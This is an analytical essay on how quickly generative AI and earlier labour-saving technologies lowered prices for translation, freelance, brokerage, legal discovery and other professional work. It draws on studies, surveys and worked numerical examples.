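Machine translation was good enough to replace some paid work years before ChatGPT. In 2016 and 2017, Google Translate switched to neural networks, a few languages at a time. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* (Yilmaz et al., 2023) used this staggered rollout to study a large freelance platform, comparing language pairs that already had the new system with pairs that didn't. A slump in the whole translation market would have hit both groups, so the new system probably caused any gap between them.

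The research review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that clients bought 13–20% fewer routine translations after the new system arrived, while demand for more creative translation held up. Translators earned less, but their prices didn't change significantly.

That makes sense if the clients who left would accept an imperfect text. Someone choosing between a $50 translation and a free one won't come back for a $10 discount. The translator loses that job but can keep charging $50 to clients who need a human translator.

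Because of the composition effect, the average price can also stay stable while individual prices fall. Suppose translators did 40 simple jobs at $30 and 60 harder ones at $100, an average of $72. If 15 of the simple jobs disappear and prices don't change, the average rises to about $79. For it to stay at $72, translators would have to cut every price by about 9%. The finding of no significant change therefore doesn't rule out modest cuts on particular kinds of text.

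Evidence from outside the platforms is similar. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released Translate as an app in 2010. In markets where people used the app more, fewer people worked as translators.

### What translators charge now

Prices fell later. Despite inflation, most freelance translators reported lower prices in the 2024 European Language Industry Survey, for the first time in the survey's history.

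新浪蜂鸟, a Chinese WeChat account, interviewed four translators for *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), which Huxiu republished. The article reports that written translation used to pay 350–500 yuan per thousand characters and now mostly pays 150–200, a fall of more than half. The older rate is what one translator charged for premium work in 2017, so comparing it with today's ordinary rate exaggerates the fall. The pandemic and foreign companies' retreat from China also reduced demand.

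The translators say that agencies have repeatedly cut their rates since 2024, by 5–15 yuan per thousand characters each time, or 3–10% of a 150-yuan rate. Agencies also began to deduct repeated text from the word count, and some low-end work now pays 30–40 yuan. By contrast, the translator who charged 3,500 yuan a day for interpreting in 2017 can now get 8,000 from clients who hire her directly for high-level work.

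Many agencies have also replaced translation with post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft. Clients expect to pay "a fraction of the price of a normal translation" for this, according to Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators*. The discount is reasonable if correcting is much faster than translating. But Rajpal (2026) points out in *From Producing to Validating* that a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can take more care to fix than the original would have taken to translate.

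Take the translator from earlier who does 2,500 words a day at 12 cents and earns $300. If an agency offers 6 cents a word for post-editing, she has to correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same. If she manages 3,500, she earns $210. The machine has made her 40% faster and 30% poorer. In general, her daily income falls when

discount per word > 1 − 1 ÷ (words per day after ÷ words per day before)

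With a 40% gain in speed, any discount above 29% leaves her worse off.

Post-editing can also cut a translator's pay without changing any of her listed prices. If half of her work moves from translation at 12 cents a word to post-editing at 6 cents, she earns an average of 9 cents a word, a quarter less than before. A survey of translation rates alone would show no change.

According to China's 2026 industry report, described in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026), people post-edited machine output in about 40% of translation tasks, and machines did nearly 30% alone. The industry's output fell in 2025, but the official count leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the money may have gone to them.

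Translators often have little say in the switch to post-editing machine translations. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes platforms that impose this work on them at low pay, and a market splitting between post-editing and premium work that still needs very good translators.

### Writing, design and coding after ChatGPT

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in writing-related occupations with others whose work AI affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. Those figures imply that each job paid about 3% less, either because prices fell or because the jobs got smaller. The study covers only the first months after the release, when the technology was much weaker, so it is no guide to the size of the effect in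 2026.

Another early study seems to show a large drop in price. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao and colleagues, 2023) compared translators with construction design freelancers. The translators took 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less, which would mean 23% less per job.

The statistical method may have produced much of that gap. Qiao and colleagues measure changes in logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers often add one to every figure first, as Liu and colleagues did for earnings. If Qiao and colleagues did the same, a translator who went from one $200 job to none would count for nearly eight times as much in the earnings result as in the jobs result. Average earnings could then appear to fall much faster than jobs even if nobody cut their price.

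Studies that count the jobs clients post have found larger declines. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors summarise two of them:

- Demirci and colleagues found that posts for writing jobs fell by 30% relative to work that depends on manual skills. Posts for software and web development fell by 21%, and those for engineering by 10%.
- Teutloff and colleagues analysed about 3 million posts up to September 2023. Demand for writing, translation and similar skills was 20–50% below its expected trend, with short jobs hit especially hard. Demand for chatbot development nearly tripled.

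These results can be consistent with the 2% that Hui and colleagues found, because the studies measure different things. If clients post fewer jobs but many freelancers leave, those who stay may each lose only a little work. Liu and colleagues found that the number of active freelancers fell, though more slowly than the number of jobs.

In Demirci's data, the remaining jobs were more complex and paid more. The average price of a job can therefore rise on a platform where many writers are losing work.

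The most recent study, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), comes from staff at OpenAI and Upwork. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, and Upwork earns fees when clients hire freelancers, so both companies benefit if people believe that freelancing will thrive alongside AI. The study leans towards that conclusion, but some of its figures are evidence against it.

The paper sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork's posts in the first half of 2026, down from about 1.8% a year earlier. From early 2023 to late 2025, 43 of 63 categories changed as they would if clients were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT. They lost share on Upwork where ChatGPT use was relatively high, or gained share where it was low. The other 20 did the opposite, so ChatGPT use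 is a rough guide to which work clients stop buying.

Web development's share fell by 2 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, the largest drop of any category. Qiao and colleagues had found web developers getting more work and earning more in the year after ChatGPT came out. AI coding tools have become much better since then, which might explain the reversal, but mobile development's share rose by 2.3 points while web development's fell. Some clients may just have wanted apps instead of websites.

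Chin and colleagues compare jobs that involve AI with other jobs in the same category and month. Fixed budgets were 52% higher for the AI jobs, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers on hourly AI contracts also worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients are buying bigger projects when AI is involved, but at almost the same hourly rate. The study doesn't track the price of the same job over time, so it can't show whether a blog post costs less than it did in 2022.

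A little evidence suggests that prices are falling in the newest kinds of work. *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), another article that Huxiu republished from a WeChat account, reports that the number of generative-AI and creative contracts on Upwork rose 90% in the year to early 2026, while their average value fell 13%. Total spending therefore rose about 65%. The smaller average could reflect lower prices, smaller projects, or both.

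Clients also hire people to fix AI's mistakes, much as they hire post-editors. Listings for this clean-up work rose 87%, but freelancers complain that clients offer too little for it, according to *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026).

Across Upwork as a whole, job posts have fallen much faster than revenue. *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* reports that posts fell 19.1% in the first half of 2026, and 29.3% for entry-level jobs. Upwork has said that AI is cutting into contracts of $500 or less. Yet its second-quarter revenue was only 1.7% lower than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). Revenue is an imperfect measure of client spending, because Upwork can change its fees, but the gap is consistent with a market that is losing mostly small jobs. Upwork (2026) describes a "rotation toward higher-value,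 more complex work". Its managers also blame changes in Google Search for the loss of clients, so AI didn't cause the whole decline.

The first effect of AI on these markets is therefore often fewer jobs, with little change in posted prices. Clients who do the work themselves with AI stop posting jobs, and a moderate price cut wouldn't bring many of them back. The pattern may also be partly due to measurement, because researchers can easily count posts, but to track prices they need to find the same kind of job posted at different times.

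### How clients use AI to bargain

Clients may be able to get a lower price without using AI, just by saying that it could do the job. Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. One of them, whom he calls Israt Jahan, does search engine optimisation and social media marketing. When she asks clients why they are offering less than her price, they tell her, "I can do this with AI, too."

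Suppose a freelancer asks $60 for a job that takes $30 worth of her time, and the client offers $45 and threatens to use AI if she refuses. If she accepts, she gains $15. If she refuses, she gains $30 if the client was bluffing and pays the full $60, but nothing if the client was serious. She should therefore accept if she thinks the client is more likely than not to use AI. But if another client would pay her $45 for the same time, accepting gains her nothing, and she may as well hold out.

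The threat therefore works best on freelancers who have no other work waiting, even if the client couldn't produce anything usable. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60–70% of a software project with AI, get stuck, and need a fairly senior developer for the rest.

Prices can also fall because freelancers undercut each other. Another participant said his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now do it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and only then AI and template sites such as Canva.

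These interviews can't show how often any of this happens. Only three of the 30 participants described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Hasan recruited participants through personal networks and Facebook groups, 25 of them were students, and he heard only their side of the negotiations. The interviews date from mid-2025, when clients' claims about AI were less believable than they are now.

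### Would the same happen in law or accounting?

Licensed professions could lose small jobs in the same way. A company that used to pay a lawyer $500 to answer a simple question about employment law can ask a chatbot instead. The lawyer's hourly rate stays the same, and the average fee per job rises because the cheapest jobs are gone. Hourly rates would then be as misleading as posted prices are on Upwork.

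Clients can also draft a contract with AI and ask a law firm to check it, which is the legal equivalent of post-editing in translation. They will expect to pay less than for a contract written from scratch. The discount should be smaller than in translation, though, because the lawyer is liable for mistakes in the advice and can't safely skim the draft. Checking a bad draft may take longer than starting from the firm's own template.

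The bargaining tactic depends on whether the client could plausibly do the work itself. It should work for a standard confidentiality agreement, but not for an audit, which a company can't do for itself. KPMG therefore had to threaten to replace its auditor with a rival firm.

The collapse in logo prices is a much poorer guide to professional fees. Licences keep most newcomers out of law and audit, and a client with a $1 million case won't hire the lowest bidder from a list of strangers. Firms also set many of their rates once a year, while freelancers may have to justify theirs several times a week.

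Weaker protections may not be enough to stop prices from falling. Translators have professional associations that publish guidance on rates, which Rajpal notes freelancers on platforms lack. Most translators in the European survey still saw their prices fall.

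## How long did earlier labour-saving technology take to lower professional prices?

Most freelance translators first reported lower prices in 2024, about seven years after Google switched to neural translation. That delay is a repricing lag, the time between a tool becoming usable and the price of the affected work falling. To measure one, we need to know when people could first buy a working tool and when the price of the same work changed. It also helps to know who got the saving and what else changed at the time, because a recession or a court ruling can also lower prices.

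The best price records come from stockbroking, where a commission is the price of the same service each time. Brokers first lost their fixed commissions, and twenty years later much of their work moved to the internet.

### Stockbrokers lose their fixed prices

For 183 years, members of the New York Stock Exchange charged commissions from a common schedule, so they competed by offering clients extras such as free research. The Securities and Exchange Commission abolished the fixed rates on 1 May 1975. *How May Day Remade Wall Street* (Zweig, 2015) quotes a man who spent that morning at a trading desk, where callers kept asking for the rate and were asked in return what they wanted it to be.

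Large investors' commissions fell almost immediately. The SEC's *The Effect of the Absence of Fixed Rates of Commissions* (1975) reports that institutions such as banks and pension funds paid 0.84% of the value of their trades in April and 0.62% in August, a fall of 26%. Individuals' commissions fell only 2.3%, from 1.73% to 1.69%.

These averages could have changed because people placed different orders. But the SEC also compared what brokers earned with what the same trades would have earned them under the old schedule, which is close to a true price index. Exchange members that dealt with the public earned 5.5% less than under the old schedule in May and 10.9% less in August. At firms that mostly served institutions, the gap reached 23.5%.

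Bulk trading was only part of the reason institutions got lower prices. Even on small orders, they paid about 15% less in August than in April, while individuals paid about 1% more on orders of under 200 shares. Institutions could also threaten to take a year's worth of trades to another broker, which gave them more bargaining power than an individual who bought shares twice a year.

NYSE commissions kept falling for over two years. Eisenach and Miller report in *Price Competition on the NYSE* that by December 1977 the commission per share had dropped 48.8% for institutions and 18.3% for individuals, and that it then levelled off. Consumer prices rose by about a sixth over that period, so commissions fell even more in real terms.

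Part of the drop was a composition effect, because the average individual order grew from 263 shares to 363 and larger orders cost less per share. At about 30 cents a share, the average order cost an individual $79 in April 1975. By the end of 1977 it cost about $89, although each share was cheaper to trade. (Popular accounts make the old prices sound higher. Kelleher (2019), in *A Farewell to Fees*, puts the cost of a trade at "a few hundred bucks", which would fit $79 in today's money.)

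Brokers had warned of cut-throat competition, but their combined commission revenue was only 1% lower in 1976 than just before the change. The stock market was recovering and people traded more, so this isn't good evidence that lower prices attracted enough extra trading to make up for the lost revenue. The firms that served institutions lost 20% of their commission revenue, and several small ones merged or closed. New discount brokers offered trades with no research or advice. By about 1980 there were 97 of them, with nearly 8% of the retail market.

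Competition had halved the price in under three years, but after 1977 it took twenty years to halve it again. Institutions' average commission fell from 13.6 cents a share in 1977 to 6.4 cents in 1997, according to Markets Media's *Flashback Friday Commission Rates*.

This case is a poor match for AI in one respect, because brokers didn't suddenly get a better tool in May 1975. The schedule had kept prices on large orders far above the cost of handling them, and the first price cuts mostly removed that margin. Lawyers have had no such schedule since the Supreme Court decided *Goldfarb* in June 1975.

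### Trading moves online

The first online brokers appeared in 1995. In early 1996, the ten leading ones charged an average of nearly $53 a trade. The average fell to about $32 by mid-1997 and about $16 by the end of that year (Harmon, 1998, *Price Wars in the Online Brokerage Biz*). The lag before prices fell was therefore two years at most.

Unger (1999), in *The Effect of Technology on the Capital Markets*, gives almost the same fall, from $52.89 to $15.75, but places it in the two years before March 1999. Harmon's article already gave the lower figure a year before that date, so the earlier dates are probably right.

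The saving went to people who placed their own orders. Clients who stayed with a full-service broker often still paid more. The share of individuals' trades made online rose from 17% in 1997 to nearly 37% in early 1999. By then, more than 100 online brokers were competing, and a booming stock market brought them plenty of new customers, so none of them needed to keep prices high to protect an old business.

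The price took another two decades to reach zero. Charles Schwab ended online commissions on American shares in October 2019 (Charles Schwab, 2019). The commission had been $4.95 a trade, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019), which quoted an analyst's prediction that competitors would "have to follow suit". A broker can afford to trade shares for free because it also earns interest on its clients' cash, but a law firm has no similar income to pay for free contracts.

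### Reading documents for lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, a stage called discovery. Somebody has to go through the files and decide which ones the other side has asked for and which are confidential between lawyer and client. Once companies kept their records electronically, a lawsuit could involve millions of files.

RAND studied 57 cases at eight very large companies for *Where the Money Goes* (2012). Reviewing documents typically accounted for 73% of the cost of producing them, collecting them for 8%, and processing them into a usable form for 19%.

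Software that could do much of this reviewing was already on sale by about 2009. With this method, called predictive coding, lawyers label a sample of perhaps one or two thousand documents as relevant or not. The software identifies which words and phrases go with each label, then estimates the probability that each remaining document is relevant. Lawyers check and correct some of its decisions, and the software updates its scores until its decisions rarely differ from theirs.

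One test on documents that lawyers had already reviewed by hand suggested that document-review software would have saved about 80% of their hours. If review is 73% of the cost, the whole bill would fall by 58%, before paying for the software. The estimate came from Equivio, which sold such software. However, there was also good reason to doubt manual review. When seven teams of lawyers reviewed the same 28,000 documents with the same instructions, one team judged 23% of the document groups relevant and another 54%.

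Even so, none of the eight companies used predictive coding, and RAND could find no publicised case of anyone using it by the end of 2011. Lawyers didn't want to be the first to defend the method to a judge, and outside firms stood to lose the revenue from reviewing documents by hand.

A federal judge approved predictive coding in 2012. By the following year, 77% of respondents in a survey of the largest American firms were using it on at least a tenth of their work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau also cites a 2013 newspaper report that the software had halved the cost of discovery in a brewery merger. This suggests a lag of about four years, but that estimate depends on one merger, and we don't know what its lawyers would have charged without the software.

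Clients had already got most of the saving because they, or their law firms, gave document review to contract lawyers, who work by the project for much less than an associate. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, conclude that much of the work had moved to contract lawyers by 2008. In invoices from 2012 to 2015, document review made up only 4.1% of the hours billed by firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

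Suppose a case has a million documents and a person can review 50 an hour.

| Who reviews them | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Associates at $300 an hour | 20,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Contract lawyers at $30 an hour | 20,000 | $600,000 |
| Contract lawyers, with software that removes 80% of the hours | 4,000 | $120,000 plus the software |

The cheaper lawyers save $5.4 million, and the software saves at most another $480,000. Attributing the entire drop from $6 million to the software would overstate its effect more than tenfold.

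The $30 rate is realistic. Contract lawyers in the Midwest charged $25 to $30 an hour around 2012, about the same as companies in India, according to ABA Journal's *Want to Hire an Outsourced Lawyer?*. RAND thought such rates couldn't go much lower, and it seems to have been right. In ComplexDiscovery's 2025 survey of 70 people in the industry, *The Human Core of eDiscovery*, the most common rate for remote review was $25 to $40. Consumer prices had risen about 40% since 2012, so reviewers may earn less in real terms, but the comparison is rough because the older figure covers only the Midwest.

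A law firm could keep the saving for itself by hiring contract lawyers cheaply and billing clients for them at associate rates. CloudNine, a discovery software company, describes a shareholder lawsuit in which the lawyers asked for associate rates for their contract reviewers. An objector argued that no reasonable client would pay more than $100 an hour for them, and the judge refused to treat contract lawyers and associates alike. Some companies avoided the problem by choosing the reviewers themselves.

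The software eventually became cheap too. In the 2025 survey, 27% of respondents reported paying less than $75 per gigabyte for predictive coding, and many clients expect it to come with the review platform at no extra charge. Nearly half paid under $25 per gigabyte for processing, according to Today's General Counsel's *EDiscovery Processing, Hosting, and Project Management Costs* (2025). A cost estimator published by the Judiciary of England and Wales assumes 75,000 pages per gigabyte and 3.5 pages per document, or about 21,000 documents per gigabyte. At the most common price for remote review, 50 cents to a dollar per document, human reviewers would charge $10,700 to $21,400 to read one gigabyte.

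Document review still accounts for 60% to 80% of legal discovery spending in many cases, much as it did in 2012. That share could have stayed the same even if software made review cheaper, because companies have far more data to search and the other stages of discovery have also become cheaper.

### Did technology slow legal fees after 2008?

Contract lawyers and predictive coding arrived during an unusually weak decade for law firms. US legal prices rose an average of 4.61% a year from 2002 to 2008 and 3.01% a year from 2009 to early 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over ten years, that difference would leave prices 14% lower than if they had kept rising at the earlier rate.

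Clients pushed for savings. Large firms collected 92.7% of their standard rates in 2005 and less than 83% in 2016. They also sent more of their own work to outside suppliers, though the share rose only from 4.9% in 2006 to 7.6% in 2016. First-year associates' share of billed hours fell from 3.4% in 2009 to 1.2% in 2014, as clients objected to paying for beginners.

The timing suggests that technology did not start the slowdown in legal price growth. Annual legal inflation fell from 5.2% in December 2008 to 3.1% in January 2009, when firms set new rates during the financial crisis. No court approved predictive coding until three years later.

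General inflation explains much of the rest. Consumer prices rose by about 2.8% a year from 2002 to 2008 and about 1.6% a year from 2009 to 2018. Legal prices therefore outpaced consumer prices by about 1.8 percentage points a year in the first period and 1.4 in the second. The Bureau found, using a regression, that the trend in legal inflation changed after the crisis, but the regression doesn't adjust for general inflation.

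In a 2017 survey, 64% of large and midsize law firms expected smaller annual rate increases to be permanent. Four years later, rates began to rise faster, and firms recovered most of what they had lost during the decade of slower increases. By October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics index for legal services was more than double its March 2009 level, an average rise of 4.2% a year.

### Baumol's cost disease

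Legal fees rose faster than other prices even in the slow decade. The economist William Baumol gave a general explanation in the 1960s, using the performing arts as his example. A string quartet still takes four players as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians now earn far more, so a concert costs more.

Suppose a factory worker and a lawyer both earn $50 an hour. The factory worker makes ten lamps an hour, so each lamp costs $5 in labour. The lawyer takes four hours to write a will, so it costs $200 in labour. Over the next few decades, better machines let the factory worker make 20 lamps an hour, and the worker's pay doubles to $100 an hour. A lamp still costs $5 in labour, but the law firm also has to pay $100 an hour, or its lawyers will leave for better-paid work. The will still takes four hours to write, but it now costs $400 because other workers became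 more productive.

Because of Baumol's cost disease, a tool that saves some of a professional's hours may only slow the rise in the price of a job. If rates rise 4% a year, hours per job have to fall by 3.8% a year to keep the price the same. Remus and Levy estimated in 2016 that existing legal software could remove 13% of lawyers' hours, or about 2.5% a year if firms took five years to adopt it, according to ABA Journal's *Experts say AI isn't replacing lawyers*. With rates rising 3.01% a year, as they did after 2008, the price of a job would still have risen by 0.4% a year, though clients would have paid less than they would have without the software.

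Generative AI can save much more than that, but hourly rates are also rising faster. Suppose the job billed at $400 an hour takes five years to fall from 100 hours to 70.

| Annual rise in the hourly rate | Price after five years | Change from $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $28,000 | −30% |
| 3% | $32,500 | −19% |
| 4% | $34,100 | −15% |
| 7.3%, as at the average US firm in 2025 | $39,800 | none |

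The cost disease accounts for only part of the 7.3%, because law firms' costs rose more slowly than their rates that year.

Even if hourly rates rose only 4% a year, the increase would cancel the whole saving after about nine years. AI would have to keep removing hours to hold the price down, and it can remove only so many if people must still meet the client and take responsibility for the advice. Those remaining hours could become even more expensive if AI raises productivity and wages elsewhere in the economy.

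Brokers avoided cost disease, the tendency of labour-intensive services to become relatively more expensive, because executing a trade eventually took almost no human time. Advising someone on what to buy still took human time, and the price of advice never fell to zero.

### Spreadsheets, tax software and computer-aided design

Three well-known office tools are harder to use as evidence because we know roughly when they went on sale, but have no reliable date for a fall in the price of the work they affected.

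VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. In the usual account, bookkeepers lost work because a program could now do the adding up, and accountants gained work because clients wanted more analysis. That account may be right about jobs, but it doesn't cover prices. Suppose a budget that took ten hours by hand takes four with a spreadsheet, and each alternative version takes another ten minutes. A client who used to buy one budget may now ask for twelve alternatives as well, which brings the work to six hours. At the same hourly rate, the bill falls by 40% and the price per version falls by over 95%, so the size of the price cut depends on whether we count the whole order or each version as the job.

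Households could buy software to prepare their own tax returns from the mid-1980s. Someone who switched from a $150 accountant to a $40 program saved $110 that year, even if accountants charged the same as before. The people who kept their accountants probably had more complicated returns, so the average fee may have risen. Congress also rewrote the tax code in 1986, which changed the work of preparing a return.

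AutoCAD, a drawing program for personal computers, came out in 1982. It saved the most time on revisions, because a drafter no longer had to redraw a whole sheet to move a wall. But in 1978 the Supreme Court had struck down the engineering profession's ban on competitive bidding, so if engineers' fees fell during the 1980s, it would be hard to tell how much was due to the software and how much to the bidding. Architects who charged a percentage of the construction cost had no reason to pass on the saving.

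### When did prices fall soonest?

| Case | Tool on sale, or rule ended | Price of the work moved | Lag in years | Who got the saving | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading, institutions | Fixed rates ended May 1975 | May 1975, settled by end of 1977 | 0 | Large investors | Stock market recovering |
| Share trading, individuals | Fixed rates ended May 1975 | Hardly by August 1975, clearly by end of 1977 | Up to 2½ | People placing larger orders, then discount brokers' clients | Same |
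| Online trading | 1995 | By mid-1997 | Up to 2 | People who placed their own orders | Stock market boom, many new brokers |
| Predictive coding | About 2009 | 2013, in one merger | About 4 (weak evidence) | Companies with very large lawsuits | Contract lawyers, court approval in 2012 |
| US legal services as a whole | No single tool | Slower rise from January 2009, no fall | Not established | Companies, for about a decade | Financial crisis, lower general inflation |
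| Spreadsheets | 1979 | Unknown | Not established | Unknown | Clients asked for more analysis |
| Tax software | Mid-1980s | At once for people who switched; unknown for accountants' fees | Not established | People who did their own returns | New tax code in 1986 |
| Computer-aided design | 1982 | Unknown | Not established | Unknown | Competitive bidding after 1978 |

Prices fell fastest when a rule that had kept them up ended. The table has only one such case, though, and that rule had held prices far above costs. Even then, individuals waited much longer than institutions for a noticeable cut, because the new freedom to negotiate helped customers with bargaining power. A trading-cost expert quoted by Zweig thinks individuals still gained the most in the long run, because they could switch to discount and online brokers.

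Technology that let customers do the work themselves also cut their costs quickly, but mainly for those who used it. Online investors paid 70% less within two years, while full-service clients often still paid old-style prices. Tax software probably worked the same way. Price indices miss this kind of saving, so they may show a much longer lag than the average customer experienced.

Prices also fell faster when clients could buy the task separately. Discount brokers could undercut other brokers because they sold the trade without the research, and companies could send document review to a $30-an-hour lawyer because it didn't require the $300-an-hour lawyer's knowledge of the case. Clients still needed time to split up work they had always bought as a package. At law firms, the outsourced share of the work grew by less than three percentage points in ten years.

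We can't tell which of these conditions matters most, because stockbroking had all three by 1997 and legal services as a whole had none of them to the same degree. Predictive coding is the most informative exception. Companies could buy document review separately, but they still waited years to use software that would have made it cheaper.

### Will AI lower prices faster?

AI is easier to adopt than these older tools and helps with many more kinds of work. An engineering firm that wanted computer-aided design in 1982 had to buy computers and teach its drafters to use them, while a law firm can try a new model on the laptops it already has. Predictive coding needs a large sample of labelled documents for every case, so it was rarely worth using on small cases, but a language model can review a single contract without the firm having to train it first.

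AI is also improving much faster than earlier labour-saving technology did. A client who found it useless for a task last year has reason to try again this year, and a firm that refuses to lower its price risks being undercut by competitors whose costs may fall again in a few months.

The history of predictive coding is a good reason not to expect rapid improvement in AI models to lower prices quickly. By 2011 the software could already save most of the hours spent on document review, and making it twice as good would not have helped a lawyer who feared a judge would object to its use. Contracts, liability and trust can delay lower prices for as long as they did before, however quickly the models improve. Rapid improvement might even lengthen the delay if firms have to test each new version before relying on it.

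But the same history suggests that such obstacles can disappear quickly. Most large firms in the survey were using predictive coding within about a year of one judge approving it, and using AI for a supplier contract or a market study doesn't require a judge's approval. A lag as short as online trading's therefore seems plausible for routine work that clients can buy separately or do themselves. These cases give little reason to expect such a short lag for a merger or a major lawsuit.

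### How far can a few old cases carry a forecast?

Including translation, the four rough lags are zero, two, four and seven years. If we generously assume that these are random draws from all the times technology could have lowered a professional price, and that AI is another draw, each of the five would be equally likely to have the longest lag. Even then, there would be a one in five chance that AI takes more than seven years.

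The cases aren't a random sample. Two of the four come from the same industry, and people remember stockbroking because its prices fell so dramatically. Good price records also tend to exist for standard services, which customers can compare most easily and which probably get cheaper soonest as a result. In the cases with no established lag, the lag may well have been longer, or the price may never have fallen, so leaving them out makes the typical lag look too short.

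The answer also depends on when we start counting. Commissions fell on the day the fixed rates ended, but that was seven years after the Justice Department first challenged those rates in 1968. If we count AI's lag from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a four-year lag would already be over. If we count from October 2026, when the best model completed a quarter of the tasks on Harvey's legal benchmark without a mistake, the same lag would run until late 2030.

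## What decides how fast lower prices spread?

Several things have to happen before a saving in hours reaches the average price, and each can take years. Firms have to use AI on the work, the two sides have to agree a new price, and the firm has to give up some of its gain. A simple formula combines them:

average price fall = share of work using AI × share of contracts repriced since × hours saved × share of the saving passed on

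Suppose firms use AI on half of their work, half of the contracts have come up for repricing since then, AI saves 30% of the hours on a job, and clients get the whole saving. The average price falls by

50% × 50% × 30% × 100% = 7.5%

If clients get only half of the saving, it falls by 3.75%.

These falls are relative to what prices would have been without AI. If firms would have raised their rates by 7% that year anyway, which is close to the 2025 average, the average price falls by 1% when clients get the whole saving and rises by 3% when they get half. If the changes take two years, prices end up 6% and 10% higher than at the start, respectively. A client would then see fees go up every year and could easily conclude that AI had saved nothing.

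The last term is the percentage fall in price divided by the percentage fall in hours, whereas pass-through compares the price with the firm's costs. If the firm keeps its old hourly rate on the job that falls from 100 hours to 70, the price also falls 30%, so the term is 100%. If the firm passes on only its cost saving, the price falls 15% and the term is 50%.

Multiplying the shares assumes that they are independent, meaning that firms use AI equally often on repriced contracts and on old ones. If both shares are 50%, the fall could be anywhere from zero, if none of the AI work is on repriced contracts, to 15%, if all of it is. The overlap is probably larger than independence implies, because routine work is easier both to put out to bid and to do with AI.

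The formula also leaves out clients who move to a cheaper firm or do the work themselves. The 7% has to be an increase that firms would have made without AI. If a firm raises its rate because an hour now produces more, that increase belongs in the last term, and including it in the 7% too would count it twice.

### How much of the work uses AI?

Most law firms and solicitors in England and Wales use AI for routine tasks such as drafting, according to their professional body, the Law Society (2026). But the share of firms that use AI is much higher than the share of work done with it. If 70% of a firm's lawyers use AI for 40% of their hours, only 28% of the firm's hours involve AI.

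The software is cheap compared with what lawyers bill. An executive at the Texas firm Jackson Walker told Bloomberg Government that firms pay $50 to $350 a month per lawyer. Even $350 a month is about half a percent of the $855,000 a year that the associate in the earlier example brings in. Firms can also expand their use of it quickly. AZA Law, a Houston litigation firm, bought licences for about 40% of its 60-person team in mid-2025, and by April 2026 about 75% of its lawyers had one.

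Security reviews, training and oversight cost a firm more than AI licences do, and these costs mean that one client's ban on AI can affect other clients. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a firm adopts AI only if the extra profit covers a fixed cost. If that cost is $2 million a year, for example, and AI saves the firm $6,000 on each job where clients allow it, the firm needs 334 such jobs a year to break even. If clients forbid AI on half of its work, it needs 667 jobs in total, so a firm with 500 jobs won't adopt AI even for the clients who want it.

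Clients who forbid AI often worry about confidentiality. They may fear, for example, that a model provider will store the details of an unannounced merger. Many large companies put their restrictions in standing guidelines for all their outside lawyers. A company that revises its guidelines can allow AI on hundreds of matters at once, so the share of work that uses AI could jump.

Liability is harder to remove. The Solicitors Regulation Authority has warned English solicitors that they remain accountable for anything generative AI produces for them, according to the law firm RPC's newsletter *Lawyers Covered* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *4 Tips for Using AI to Max Fee Awards* explains that a New York lawyer who signs a filing prepared with AI certifies that they have checked it for invented cases.

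Lawyers who don't check AI's work can lose far more than they save. A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from an insurance case for relying on fictitious citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). Pinsent Masons, a large firm, also gave a court references that AI had invented, then used AI to write an explanatory letter that was also wrong, according to Chambers' *What are the risks of using AI for law firms*.

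Some lawyers think that having to check AI's work cancels most of its benefit. The researcher Joshua Yuvaraj calls this the verification-value paradox. He argues that as AI makes legal work faster, lawyers have to spend correspondingly more time verifying it. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) uses this idea to answer clients who ask when AI will cut their legal bills by 20%, and argues that AI's net value may be negligible for core legal work.

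The timed trials are evidence against the strong version of this argument. Students who reviewed debt lawsuits with an AI assistant were about 26% faster, including the time they spent checking. But they weren't signing anything a judge could punish them for, so practising lawyers may check more carefully and save less time.

### How often do prices come up for renewal?

A plain hourly bill needs no renegotiation, because it falls as soon as the hours do. The share repriced is effectively 100%, and the firm's chance to take back the saving comes when it next sets its rates, usually in January. For other prices, the length of the agreement matters a great deal. If agreements expire evenly over time, the shares repriced are:

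| How long the price lasts | Example | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | Freelance work, most consulting projects | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| One year | Audit fees between tenders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three years | A company's agreement with its approved law firms | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Five years | Large IT contracts | 20% | 60% | 100% |
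| Ten years | Audit tenders at large British companies | 10% | 30% | 50% |

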